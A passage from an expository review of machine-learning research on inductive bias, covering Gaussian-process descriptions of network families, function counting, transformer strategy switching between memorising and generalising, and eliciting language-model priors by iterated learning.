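They offer explanations for both exceptions. In the "pendulum" dataset, networks with the tanh activation function caused the reversal, and the Matérn kernel may describe those networks badly. The "protein" dataset is hard for Gaussian processes to fit at all. These explanations are plausible, but they mean a user needs to check the kernel's fit before trusting the prediction. An engineer who has correct outputs for the validation set can measure the error there directly. The kernel method needs only the networks' predictions at those inputs, so it would be more useful where correct outputs are scarce.

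A smaller experiment in the paper's supplement comes closer to treating a family of networks as a prior, because it predicts which family will generalize better before any training. The researchers fitted kernels to untrained sine and ReLU networks, then calculated how probable some target data were under each kernel (the marginal likelihood). The family whose kernel gave the higher marginal likelihood had the lower test error after training. This held for targets generated by each kind of network and for a simple sine curve, at several learning rates. However, the problems were tiny and the experiment compared only two families.

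### Limits of the Gaussian process description

Li and colleagues studied only regression, where outputs are numbers, and small feed-forward networks, which pass information in one direction, from input to output. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, and so does fitting the Gaussian process. The computation for fitting grows with the cube of the number of predictions, so doubling the predictions multiplies it by eight.

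This second obstacle has become smaller. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (Lin, 2025) replaces the usual matrix calculation with a series of approximate steps that suit modern hardware, and demonstrates the approach on datasets of up to five million examples. But this doesn't make training the networks any cheaper, and most researchers can't afford to train even two copies of a large language model from different random seeds.

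The description itself also has limits. Both kernels in these experiments depend only on the difference between two inputs, so using them means assuming that a function is equally smooth everywhere, but the curve in the influence experiment was smoother in some places than in others.

A Gaussian process also can't describe a family of networks that splits into two groups. If half the networks score the green circle 1 and the other half score it −1, a bell curve fitted to these scores peaks at 0, a score that no network gave. The one-parameter colour-preference model describes a cue conflict better.

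### Counting functions directly

When the inputs and outputs are discrete, a researcher can avoid choosing a kernel by repeatedly giving a network random parameters and recording which function it computes. The share of networks that compute a function is that function's prior probability, given the architecture and the method of drawing parameters.

Two shapes and two colours give four possible objects. With two names, there are 16 possible functions, four of which fit the original examples of a dax and a fep. Suppose 6 per cent of random networks follow the colour rule, 3 per cent follow the shape rule, 2 per cent follow "everything except a purple circle is a dax" and 1 per cent follow "everything except a green diamond is a fep". Of the networks that fit both examples, (6 + 2) ÷ 12, or about 67 per cent, label the green circle a dax. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for functions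 that fit the examples and 0 for the rest.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, did this for functions that give a yes-or-no answer to each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with ten layers of 40 units, and measured the complexity of each resulting function by how short a compression method could make its list of 128 answers. By this measure, a function that always answers yes is very simple, and one whose answers look random is complex.

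Simple functions were far more common. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that the probability of a function *f* falls exponentially with its complexity *K*:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* don't depend on the function. Each additional unit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. In the standard network, it also roughly halves the probability of each one, so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the preference for simple functions were less steep, complex functions would have most of the probability.

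Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the preference. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution makes complex functions more common in networks with the tanh activation function, though it makes hardly any difference in ReLU networks. They trained tanh networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of either 1 or 8 until the networks had learned 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64.

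The networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the target function was simple. Their most common solution tended to be more complex than the target, while the standard networks' most common solution tended to be simpler. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. An unbiased learner, which picked at random among the functions that fitted the training examples, did no better than chance on any target, because about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fitted.

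Even the weakened networks were strongly biased toward simple functions. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

Larger initial weights might also change how training proceeds, so the prior may not be what made the difference. The best reply to this objection comes from another part of the same study, where Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be. They multiplied the prior from random networks by the likelihood of a function fitting the training set. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ of getting *m* training examples right, which is 0.35 for 10 examples and 0.001 for 64 when ε is 0.1. The calculation did not involve training,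 but its predictions matched the main trends for both kinds of network, several targets and several sizes of training set.

Nobody can count functions this way for photographs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the researchers showed that a wider spread of initial weights and more layers led to worse generalisation. They also found that the wider spread made complex functions more common in random networks on MNIST. This is consistent with the small experiment, but they couldn't repeat the Bayesian prediction.

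Counting requires no assumption about smoothness and would detect a family whose networks split into groups that learn different functions. But most of the 10³⁸ functions have a probability well below one in 100 million, so any given one of them will probably not appear even in 100 million samples. A preference for low complexity also doesn't predict whether a network will learn the colour rule or the shape rule, because the two are equally simple.

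### Architecture or gradient descent?

Random networks show the bias of the architecture and the initial weights. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Gradient descent may have its own bias, and if it does, a prior obtained by counting will describe trained networks badly.

To separate the effect of the architecture from that of gradient descent, researchers compare gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a set fits the training data. Guess and check is far too slow for practical use, but its results follow the counted prior exactly. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that it generalised about as well as gradient descent, which would mean that generalisation comes mostly from the architecture.

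Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, disagreed and identified confounding factors in the earlier experiments. They found that, with small training sets, wider networks generalised better under gradient descent but not under guess and check, so they attributed the benefit of width to gradient descent. Deeper networks generalised worse under both procedures, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture.

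In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) addressed the dispute with proofs about matrix factorisation, a simplified network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements, given that the table has a simple underlying structure. They proved that, for several activation functions, guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the training data. Gradient descent is known to do well in cases like these, so the architecture alone is not enough to generalise well in this setting.

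The reason is related to Neal's result. In a very wide network of this type with random weights, the entries of the table are almost independent, so measuring some of them reveals almost nothing about the rest.

They proved the opposite for depth. In a linear network with suitably scaled weights, guess and check improves as layers are added and eventually becomes perfect. This contradicts Peleg and Hein's finding that depth is harmful, although Alexander and colleagues note that Peleg and Hein were cautious about it. The proofs cover a much simpler system than the networks in the experiments, so they can't settle which result applies to ordinary networks.

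Mingard and colleagues' successful predictions came from networks only 40 units wide, and they too accept that gradient descent may add useful biases. Their prior is therefore a reasonable first approximation for small networks, but there is less reason to trust the method for very wide ones.

A Gaussian process fitted to trained networks captures any effect of gradient descent, but can't separate it from the effect of the architecture. To separate them, one could fit one kernel to networks trained by gradient descent and another to networks found by guess and check on the same data. Any difference between the kernels would come from the training procedure. This would only be feasible for very small problems, since guess and check has to find networks that fit the data by chance.

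### Inductive bias in bits

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, reduce the description to a single number, the amount of inductive bias that a task requires. They start with a broad collection of functions that a learner might end up with after training, called the hypothesis space. The required bias is:

$$I = -\log_2 P(\text{test error} \le \varepsilon)$$

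Here *P* is the probability that a function drawn from the hypothesis space has a test error of ε or less. If one function in 1,024 is good enough, the task requires 10 bits. In the dax example, two of the four naming schemes that fit the training data call the green circle a dax, so getting that answer requires 1 bit. Getting "fep" also requires 1 bit, because the number measures how much guidance the learner needs, not which feature the guidance should favour.

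The researchers used two hypothesis spaces: a Gaussian process with a very flexible kernel, and fully connected nine-layer networks trained from different random starting points. In Omniglot, the learner sees one example of each of five handwritten characters and has to recognise new examples. The pendulum task is to keep a pole balanced.

| Task | Bits required, Gaussian process | Bits required, neural networks |
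|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Boopathy and colleagues conclude that simply choosing a neural network supplies a large amount of inductive bias, over 2,500 bits for MNIST. That figure depends on the kernel they used for comparison, which had a fixed lengthscale of 1. Fitting the lengthscale to the images might have narrowed the gap considerably.

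The estimates also rely heavily on extrapolation. A requirement of 37.6 bits means about one trained network in 200 billion would reach the target error, and nobody can train enough networks to find one. So the researchers trained a manageable number, fitted a scaled chi-squared distribution to their test errors, and used its far tail to estimate the probability. They show that the curve fits well where there are samples. For the Gaussian process on MNIST, the implied probability is about 1 in 10⁷⁷³, and a slight error in the shape of the curve could change that figure enormously.

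The same method can score an existing network by taking its published test error as the target. On a dataset of house numbers, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scored 67.5 bits, and the later DenseNet scored 507.1. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet scored only 7.2 bits and AlexNet scored zero. A score of zero is supposed to mean that a random member of the hypothesis space does at least as well as the network. That is hard to believe, because fully connected networks are usually much less accurate than convolutional ones on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The ranking of tasks in the table is more credible than these scores for individual networks.

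## Predicting which strategy a transformer learns

Counting functions and fitting kernels both start with an enormous space of functions that a network might compute. A researcher who knows exactly how the training data were generated can sometimes narrow this space to two candidates. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this for small transformers that learn in context. It describes two sensible strategies and gives a formula that predicts which one a network follows and when it switches.

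The approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that the psychologist John Anderson introduced. It explains behaviour as the best response to a task under stated limits. A network's task is to reduce the training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training data. The network's limits are that it learns inefficiently and favours simple solutions.

### Two strategies for the same urns

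In the simplest of the study's three settings, each task is an urn containing balls of several colours. The researchers first draw *D* urns at random from a distribution in which every mix of colours is equally likely, and they call *D* the task diversity. To make a training sequence, they pick one urn, then repeatedly draw a ball and put it back. The network has to predict each ball's colour from the earlier ones, and nothing in the sequence identifies the urn.

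Both strategies use Bayes' rule to infer the urn's contents from the balls drawn so far, but they start from different priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the *D* urns used in training, while the generalising predictor's covers the whole distribution those urns came from.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 20 per cent red balls and one with 80 per cent, and all the other balls are blue. The first four draws are three reds and a blue. The memorising predictor gives the mostly red urn a probability of:

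$$\frac{0.8^3\times 0.2}{0.8^3\times 0.2+0.2^3\times 0.8}=\frac{0.1024}{0.1088}\approx 0.94$$

The probability that the next ball is red is therefore 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.76. The generalising predictor starts with a prior in which every proportion of red from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Bayes' rule then amounts to adding one imaginary ball of each colour to the count, so the probability of red is (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.67.

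Those two answers are close, but they can differ widely for an urn from outside the training set. If 55 of the first 100 balls from a new urn are red, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 0.55. The memorising predictor assumes the balls came from one of its two urns. The draws are about a million times more likely under the mostly red urn, so the predictor gives red a probability of 0.80.

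A network can also fall between the two strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues model its prediction as an average of the two predictors' answers, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the strategies. The log-odds, η, are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the memorising predictor's weight to the generalising predictor's. The weights are equal when η is 0. If η is 1, the memorising predictor's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and the network's probability of red after the four draws is 0.73 × 0.76 + 0.27 × 0.67, or about 0.74.

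The other two settings have the same structure. In linear regression, each task is a hidden set of coefficients that turns a list of numbers into one noisy output, and the prompt contains examples of inputs and outputs. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method for estimating coefficients from examples. The memorising predictor averages the coefficients used in training, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. In classification, the network has to label an item after a slightly different version of it has appeared with its label earlier in the prompt. The generalising predictor copies that label, while the memorising predictor ignores the prompt and uses the label the item had in training.

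### Why a network would generalise at all

The memorising predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. The training objective does not reward good predictions about other urns, so it is puzzling that networks ever learn to make them.

Earlier researchers had found two patterns in when transformers memorise and when they generalise. Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers trained on a few regression tasks behave like the memorising predictor, whereas those trained on enough tasks behave like ridge regression. The number of tasks at which the behaviour changes is called the task-diversity threshold. Singh and colleagues reported the same year that a network can learn to generalise in context and then lose the ability as training continues, which is known as transient generalisation.

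Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced both patterns in all three settings. They compared each network's predictions with those of the two predictors using a relative distance, which is 0 when the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the memorising one. For a fixed length of training, this distance fell from near 1 to near 0 as task diversity rose. At intermediate diversities, a single network's distance started closer to 0 and rose towards 1 during training.

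### Weighing loss against complexity

The formula for the log-odds starts from Bayes' rule. Let *M* and *G* be the memorising and generalising predictors and *S* the training data. Taking logarithms turns the rule's multiplication into addition:

$$\ln\frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(G\mid S)}=\ln\frac{P(S\mid M)}{P(S\mid G)}+\ln\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from training. In the urn example, the memorising predictor gives the sequence of four draws a probability of 0.0544 and the generalising predictor gives it 0.05. This sequence therefore adds the logarithm of their ratio, 0.08, to the log-odds. An ideal learner with no initial preference would reach log-odds of 1 after about a dozen such sequences. In general, if the memorising predictor's average loss is lower by Δ*L*, *N* sequences add *N*Δ*L*.

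Real networks learn far more slowly, and the first assumption accounts for this. A network's loss usually falls along a power law during training, with the remaining excess shrinking in proportion to 1/*N*^α, so the network learns less from later steps than from earlier ones. Wurgaft and colleagues replace *N* with an effective amount of data, γ*N*^(1−α), because the sum of 1/*n*^α over *N* steps grows as *N*^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice the evidence.

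The second assumption is that a predictor's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−*K*^β), where *K* is the predictor's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If β were 1, each extra bit would halve the probability, much like the exponential preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured in random networks. The exponent β adjusts for the difference between a program's length and the difficulty of building the same computation into a transformer.

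Putting the two together gives:

$$\eta(N,D)=\underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)}_{\text{loss term}}-\underbrace{\ln 2\,\left(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)}_{\text{complexity term}}$$

The researchers calculate Δ*L* by running both predictors on training sequences, and they fit α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour. Treating γ as a constant in the fit is a loose step, because the derivation defines it using a predictor's own average loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with *D*.

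Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers estimate it by compression. They write each predictor as Python code, remove the comments and unneeded spaces, and add any data the predictor needs, including the table of training urns for the memorising predictor. They compress the code and data together with four standard compression tools and use the smallest result. The generalising predictor needs no table, but the memorising predictor's table grows with every extra urn, so that predictor becomes more complex as task diversity rises.

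The exponent β makes a large difference. Suppose the generalising predictor compresses to 10,000 bits and the memorising predictor to 11,000. With β equal to 1, the memorising predictor starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable, and no realistic amount of training could make up for that. With β equal to 0.5, it starts out only about 30 times less probable.

### From generalising to memorising

The complexity term stays fixed during training while the loss term grows. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and γΔ*L* is 0.02 for the two predictors above.

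| Training steps | Loss term | Complexity term | Log-odds | Weight of memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 3.38 | −2.75 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 3.38 | −1.38 | 0.20 |
| 28,600 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 6.32 | 3.38 | 2.94 | 0.95 |

The network generalises early because the simpler strategy starts with a large advantage, and it memorises later because the evidence eventually outweighs that advantage. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover time:

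$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here it is (3.38 ÷ 0.02)², or about 28,600 steps.

Suppose the researcher doubles the number of tasks. The table grows by another 1,000 bits, which raises the complexity term to 6.62. The training set also resembles the full distribution more closely, so memorising it helps less. If γΔ*L* falls to 0.01, the crossover comes after about 438,000 steps, roughly 15 times as late. A researcher who stopped at 100,000 steps would see one network that had memorised its tasks and another that had generalised, and might conclude that the threshold lay between the two task counts.

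With very few tasks, the table is small and memorising reduces the loss a lot, so the network memorises almost from the start.

### How well the formula fits

For each combination of setting, network width, prompt length and task size, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 transformers on different numbers of tasks, up to 4,096. Copies saved during training show how behaviour varies with training time and task diversity. They fitted the three parameters to 80 per cent of these training-time and task-diversity conditions and kept the rest for testing.

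They did this for 72 maps. On average, the formula's predictions had an *R*² of 0.97 with the networks' outputs in linear regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting. An earlier method fits the weights separately for every condition, so it needs more than 900 numbers for many of these maps and can't predict a condition it hasn't fitted.

These scores make the formula look somewhat better than it is. When there are many tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so any weighting of them would predict the network well. Comparing the fitted weight with the relative distance, which the researchers did not use in fitting, is a better test. The correlations between the two were 0.99 for regression, 0.98 for classification and 0.99 for urns.

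Both assumptions also seem necessary. Removing α made the formula predict memorisation much too early, and removing β made it penalise complexity far too heavily.

The formula does not cover the start of training, when a network matches neither predictor and may give the same average answer to every input. The researchers exclude this period by measuring how closely the best mixture of the two predictors matches the network at each checkpoint, and keeping only the checkpoints where the match is good. This is reasonable because an untrained network has no strategy, but it means that the high scores describe only networks already known to resemble some mixture of the two.

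### Testing new predictions

A formula with fitted parameters is more convincing if it predicts something nobody has looked for. This formula predicts that the relative distance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against *N*^(1−α), and that behaviour changes fastest near the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues found both, but they fitted the curve to each training run with three more parameters, so this is a fairly lenient test.

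Testing the prediction about crossover times required longer training, because the time should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The researchers trained a network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and one on 512 urns for 10 million, compared with 100,000 steps in the main experiments. The crossover time did grow faster than linearly with the number of urns, but the last two crossovers came later than the formula predicted.

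For this experiment, the researchers gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. With a constant learning rate, the networks' movement towards memorising often levelled off early, whereas the formula predicts that it will continue until memorisation is complete. Lowering the rate helped, but not reliably. In linear regression, it worked when training began with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for this. The optimiser's behaviour evidently matters, but the formula has no separate term for it.

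The experiments also cast doubt on a fixed threshold. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks approached both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, and approached the memorising predictor faster. If that continues, networks above the threshold may eventually memorise too, but the training runs were too short to test this.

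Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased. The complexity penalty therefore seems to be weaker in larger networks, so a researcher can't assume that a large network will learn the general solution because a small one does.

### Problems with the candidates and the complexity measure

The researchers chose the two candidate strategies themselves, so they could have missed a better one. They respond that the obvious alternatives, such as always predicting the average, fit poorly soon after training begins. They expect their approach to extend easily to tasks with more than two plausible strategies. One such task uses Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before it. Earlier work identified four strategies for this task.

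*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for the choice of these two predictors. The researchers recorded the predictions of many regression networks throughout training and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which those predictions varied. The analysis did not use either predictor, yet the second direction it found corresponded to the difference between memorising and ridge regression. However, the first two directions together explained only 27.5 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions.

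Compression is a rough guide to what is difficult for a transformer. It failed most clearly in three of the classification maps, where networks trained on few items memorised them even though memorising hardly reduced the loss and the two predictors' code compressed to about the same size. Remembering a few items is apparently much easier for a transformer than copying a label from the prompt. The researchers therefore multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in those maps. They report this correction, but they could make it only because they already knew how the networks behaved.

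They call this a crucial limitation and suggest using complexity measures that depend on the architecture. For now, the formula has to be fitted again in each setting, so it can extend the results of already-trained networks but can't replace them.

The main fits also use sequences from the training tasks. The two strategies can differ most on new tasks, as with the urn that produced 55 red balls in 100, and these are usually the tasks a user cares about. The researchers checked that networks' performance on new tasks rises and falls as transient generalisation implies, but they leave predicting the individual answers on those tasks for later work.

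These objections reflect a general worry that rational analysis can make almost any behaviour look optimal if the researcher may choose the limits. Wurgaft and colleagues respond that a description this predictive is probably close to the truth. Other researchers had also already observed these limits in networks. This is a fair defence of using power laws and simplicity in general, but a weaker defence of the exact form of the penalty, since there is little support for *K*^β except that it fits.

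### Measuring complexity in the network itself

Carroll and colleagues offer a rival account of the same trade-off, based on singular learning theory. This is a branch of statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. They measure a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ, which is roughly the number of parameters the solution really uses. They estimate λ by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss rises. If many changes have no effect, λ is low.

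For a Bayesian learner that has seen *n* samples, the theory gives approximate log-odds of:

$$\ln\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}\approx n\,\Delta L-(\lambda_M-\lambda_G)\ln n$$

The complexity penalty grows slowly with the amount of data, whereas in the other formula it is fixed. The loss term still outweighs the penalty once there is enough data. If the loss gap is 0.01 and the coefficients differ by 50, this happens at about 54,500 samples.

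The researchers trained two-layer transformers on linear regression, with either a fixed set of one to 32,768 tasks or new tasks in every sequence. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

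The measured coefficients partly support the theory. The memorising networks' coefficients rose with the number of tasks and overtook the coefficient for ridge regression at about the point where transient generalisation began. Above 32 tasks they stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues suggest may be because these networks had not fully memorised their tasks. If the levelling-off is real, the shrinking loss gap alone, not growing complexity, would have to explain why crossovers keep getting later beyond 32 tasks.

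Measuring complexity in the network avoids the arbitrary choice of programming language and compression method. But the coefficient belongs to a particular trained network, so the researchers can't calculate it beforehand for an ideal predictor. Their account predicts the order of events, while Wurgaft and colleagues predict the outputs.

Neither account settles what happens at high task diversity. Both imply that a network will eventually memorise if doing so lowers the loss at all, yet Carroll and colleagues saw networks that kept using ridge regression throughout training. They list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons but don't reach a conclusion. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead proposes a critical diversity, about 7,000 tasks in its setting, above which a network never switches to memorising. This will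 be hard to resolve by training alone, because an experiment of limited length can't distinguish a network that would memorise very late from one that never would.

Carroll and colleagues note another limit, which is that a simple trade-off between loss and complexity can't explain grokking, where a network memorises first and generalises later, because the network moves towards the simpler solution. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their framework might explain the grammar experiments of Qin and colleagues, in which the training sentences determined whether a network learned the tree-structure rule, but they have not tested this.

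### Is generalising just unfinished memorising?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that generalising is an early stage of memorising, whereas both accounts above treat the two as competing strategies. They analysed kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, on the same linear regression problem. As it learns the memorising solution, it first learns the average of the training tasks, then a simple polynomial that happens to be close to ridge regression, and finally the details that identify particular tasks. So a learner halfway to memorising already generalises, and further training undoes this.

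In this account, the early pieces depend only on the mean and spread of the training tasks, and the later ones depend on finer features of their distribution. The account therefore predicts that removing those finer features would make memorisation come much later, even with the same number of tasks.

Turnbull and Simon tested this by training 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks, all with the same mean and spread. One set was an ordinary random sample. For the other two, they arranged the tasks symmetrically and reduced their excess kurtosis, which measures how the tails of a distribution differ from those of a bell curve. The network trained on the random sample began memorising first. The network whose tasks had 30 per cent of the usual excess kurtosis began later, and the one whose tasks had none was still generalising when training ended.

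This is hard to explain with the complexity term in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. A table of 256 tasks should compress to about the same size in all three cases, or smaller if the compressor can exploit the symmetry, and a smaller table would make memorising easier. The loss term might still explain the delay, and fitting the formula to these networks would show whether it does.

In a more extreme case, Turnbull and Simon trained a simpler kind of network, whose internal features stay fixed, on only four tasks in three dimensions. They chose tasks with a mean of zero and equal spread in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorised the original four after a billion samples. Task diversity may therefore matter mainly because a large random sample resembles the distribution it came from. But the theory covers only linear regression with normally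 distributed inputs, and real training data are rarely so balanced.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a model of documents made from a mixture of topics. The amount of data needed to learn the in-context solution depends on vocabulary size but not on the number of topics. Specialising to the training topics takes longer when there are more of them, so the period of generalisation is longer.

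### Finding out which prior a network has

All these comparisons assume that a network whose predictions match a Bayesian predictor has something like that predictor's prior. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested whether predictions matched in cases where they knew the correct prior. They trained one transformer on coins that came up heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, and another on coins whose bias could be anything. These two sets of coins correspond to the two priors in the urn example, but each network was trained only on data for which one of the priors was correct, so the strategies did not compete.

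On coins with a bias of 20 or 80 per cent, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For the two ideal Bayesian predictors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

In a harder test, Feder and Urbanke changed a rule that had held throughout training. Each symbol stood for a pair of values, and in training the two values always changed independently. For the test, they scrambled the symbols so that the values were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence can't learn the new pattern, however long the sequence is. In one version of the test, they calculated that it should be left with an excess loss of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.299. The prior from training therefore predicted an error that the transformer would keep making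 on unfamiliar data, as well as its successes.

Two predictors can make the same prediction from different priors. Before the first ball is drawn, the memorising predictor, with urns of 20 and 80 per cent red, and the generalising predictor both give red a probability of 0.5. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, therefore recover the network's prior using predictive Monte Carlo. They start the network with an empty prompt, let it generate a long sequence and calculate the proportion of red. That proportion is one sample from the network's prior over urns. After many repetitions, a network that had memorised the two urns would produce proportions clustered around 20 and 80 per cent, while one that generalised would produce every proportion about equally often. Starting from a non-empty prompt gives samples from the posterior.

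Aswadi and colleagues applied this method to urns, linear regression and Markov chains. Networks trained on few tasks had priors close to the set of training tasks. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalisation appeared in the recovered posteriors, so neither is an artefact of comparing predictions. For urns with prompts of 16 balls, the threshold appeared in the posteriors but not in the predictions.

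When the researchers gave a regression network trained on eight tasks a prompt from a task outside that set, its recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor. The network may be doing something else on unfamiliar tasks, in which case a mixture of the two strategies is the wrong description for them. Or the method may have failed. It requires that the order of the examples makes no difference to the network in the long run, and nobody has been able to verify this for a trained transformer. Aswadi and colleagues say they do not know which explanation is right.

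## Recovering a language model's prior by iterated learning

Predictive Monte Carlo suits a network that continues bare sequences of symbols. A chatbot can be asked directly for its predictions, but this often fails to reveal its prior. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4 for the dates of events such as the first Mars colony. Its replies were usually apologies for being unable to be precise, or ranges as wide as 2040 to 2100. They instead used iterated learning, a chain of questions in which each answer is used to generate the data for the next question.

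To estimate GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans, a researcher asks it what age a random 40-year-old man might reach. If GPT-4 answers 78, the researcher picks a random age between 1 and 78, as if meeting the man at a random moment in his life, and asks the same question about a man of that age. After enough rounds, the starting age no longer affects the answers. Under certain assumptions, the distribution of these answers is then GPT-4's prior.

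A chain of learners can reveal a weak prior that barely affects any single answer. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, showed students objects that each had two invented names, then had them choose a name for each object ten times. On average, the students used the names about as often as they had heard them. But when each student learned from the previous student's choices, the less common names disappeared. By the fourth student in every chain, each object had only one name.

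### Why the chain settles on the prior

Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives how this process behaves when the learners are Bayesian.

In the dax and fep example, a learner gives the shape rule a prior of 0.8 and the colour rule 0.2. It hears a name for the purple diamond, which is a dax by shape and a fep by colour. It then adopts one of the rules and names the purple diamond for the next learner, using the wrong name for that rule one time in ten. As calculated earlier, a learner that hears "fep" gives the shape rule a posterior of 0.31, and one that hears "dax" gives it 0.97.

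Suppose the first teacher follows the colour rule. The table gives the probability that later learners adopt the shape rule, depending on how they choose a rule.

| Learner | Samples a rule from the posterior | Always takes the more probable rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 3rd | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 5th | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 10th | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Eventually | 0.80 | 0.50 |

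The learners who sample end up at their prior of 0.8. The others end up at 0.5, as they would with any prior between 0.1 and 0.9, so we can learn almost nothing about the prior from their chain.

The proof for sampling is short. Suppose the current hypothesis *h* already follows the prior. The probability that the next learner adopts hypothesis *h*′ is then:

$$\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\sum_h P(d\mid h)P(h)=\sum_d P(h'\mid d)P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h')P(h')=P(h')$$

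The inner sum is the overall probability of the data *d*. Bayes' rule gives the next step, and the last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under *h*′ add up to 1. So once the hypotheses follow the prior, they keep following it.

This procedure is a Gibbs sampler, which draws samples from a joint distribution by repeatedly redrawing one variable given the current values of the others. Here the variables are the hypothesis and the data. Existing results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply, including that the distance between the distribution of hypotheses and the prior shrinks geometrically with each round.

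The proof assumes that every learner has the same prior, so the researcher can't change the model or the prompt partway through. It also assumes that the learner's likelihood matches how the data are generated. If GPT-4 treats a question about a 61-year-old as evidence that he is ill, the chain won't recover GPT-4's prior for ordinary men. The chain must also be able to get from any hypothesis to any other, or it could get stuck in one state whatever the prior. Finally, the learner must sample from its posterior.

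A settled chain is not evidence that these assumptions hold. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, point out that a language model's answers may not fit any single joint distribution. For example, its guesses about a cat's breed given the cat's age may be inconsistent with its guesses about age given breed. If every value always has some chance of being chosen, a chain built from these answers still settles on one distribution, but that distribution is a compromise between inconsistent answers.

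The compromise can still be useful. Choi and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge 64 proposed solutions to maths problems together, revising one judgement at a time in view of the others. Its judgements were right 88.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 per cent when it went through the solutions once in random order. But this improvement doesn't establish that the model had one coherent prior to begin with.

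### What the chains recovered from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths chose tasks that psychologists had already used to recover people's priors. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task and set the temperature to 1 so that GPT-4's answers could vary.

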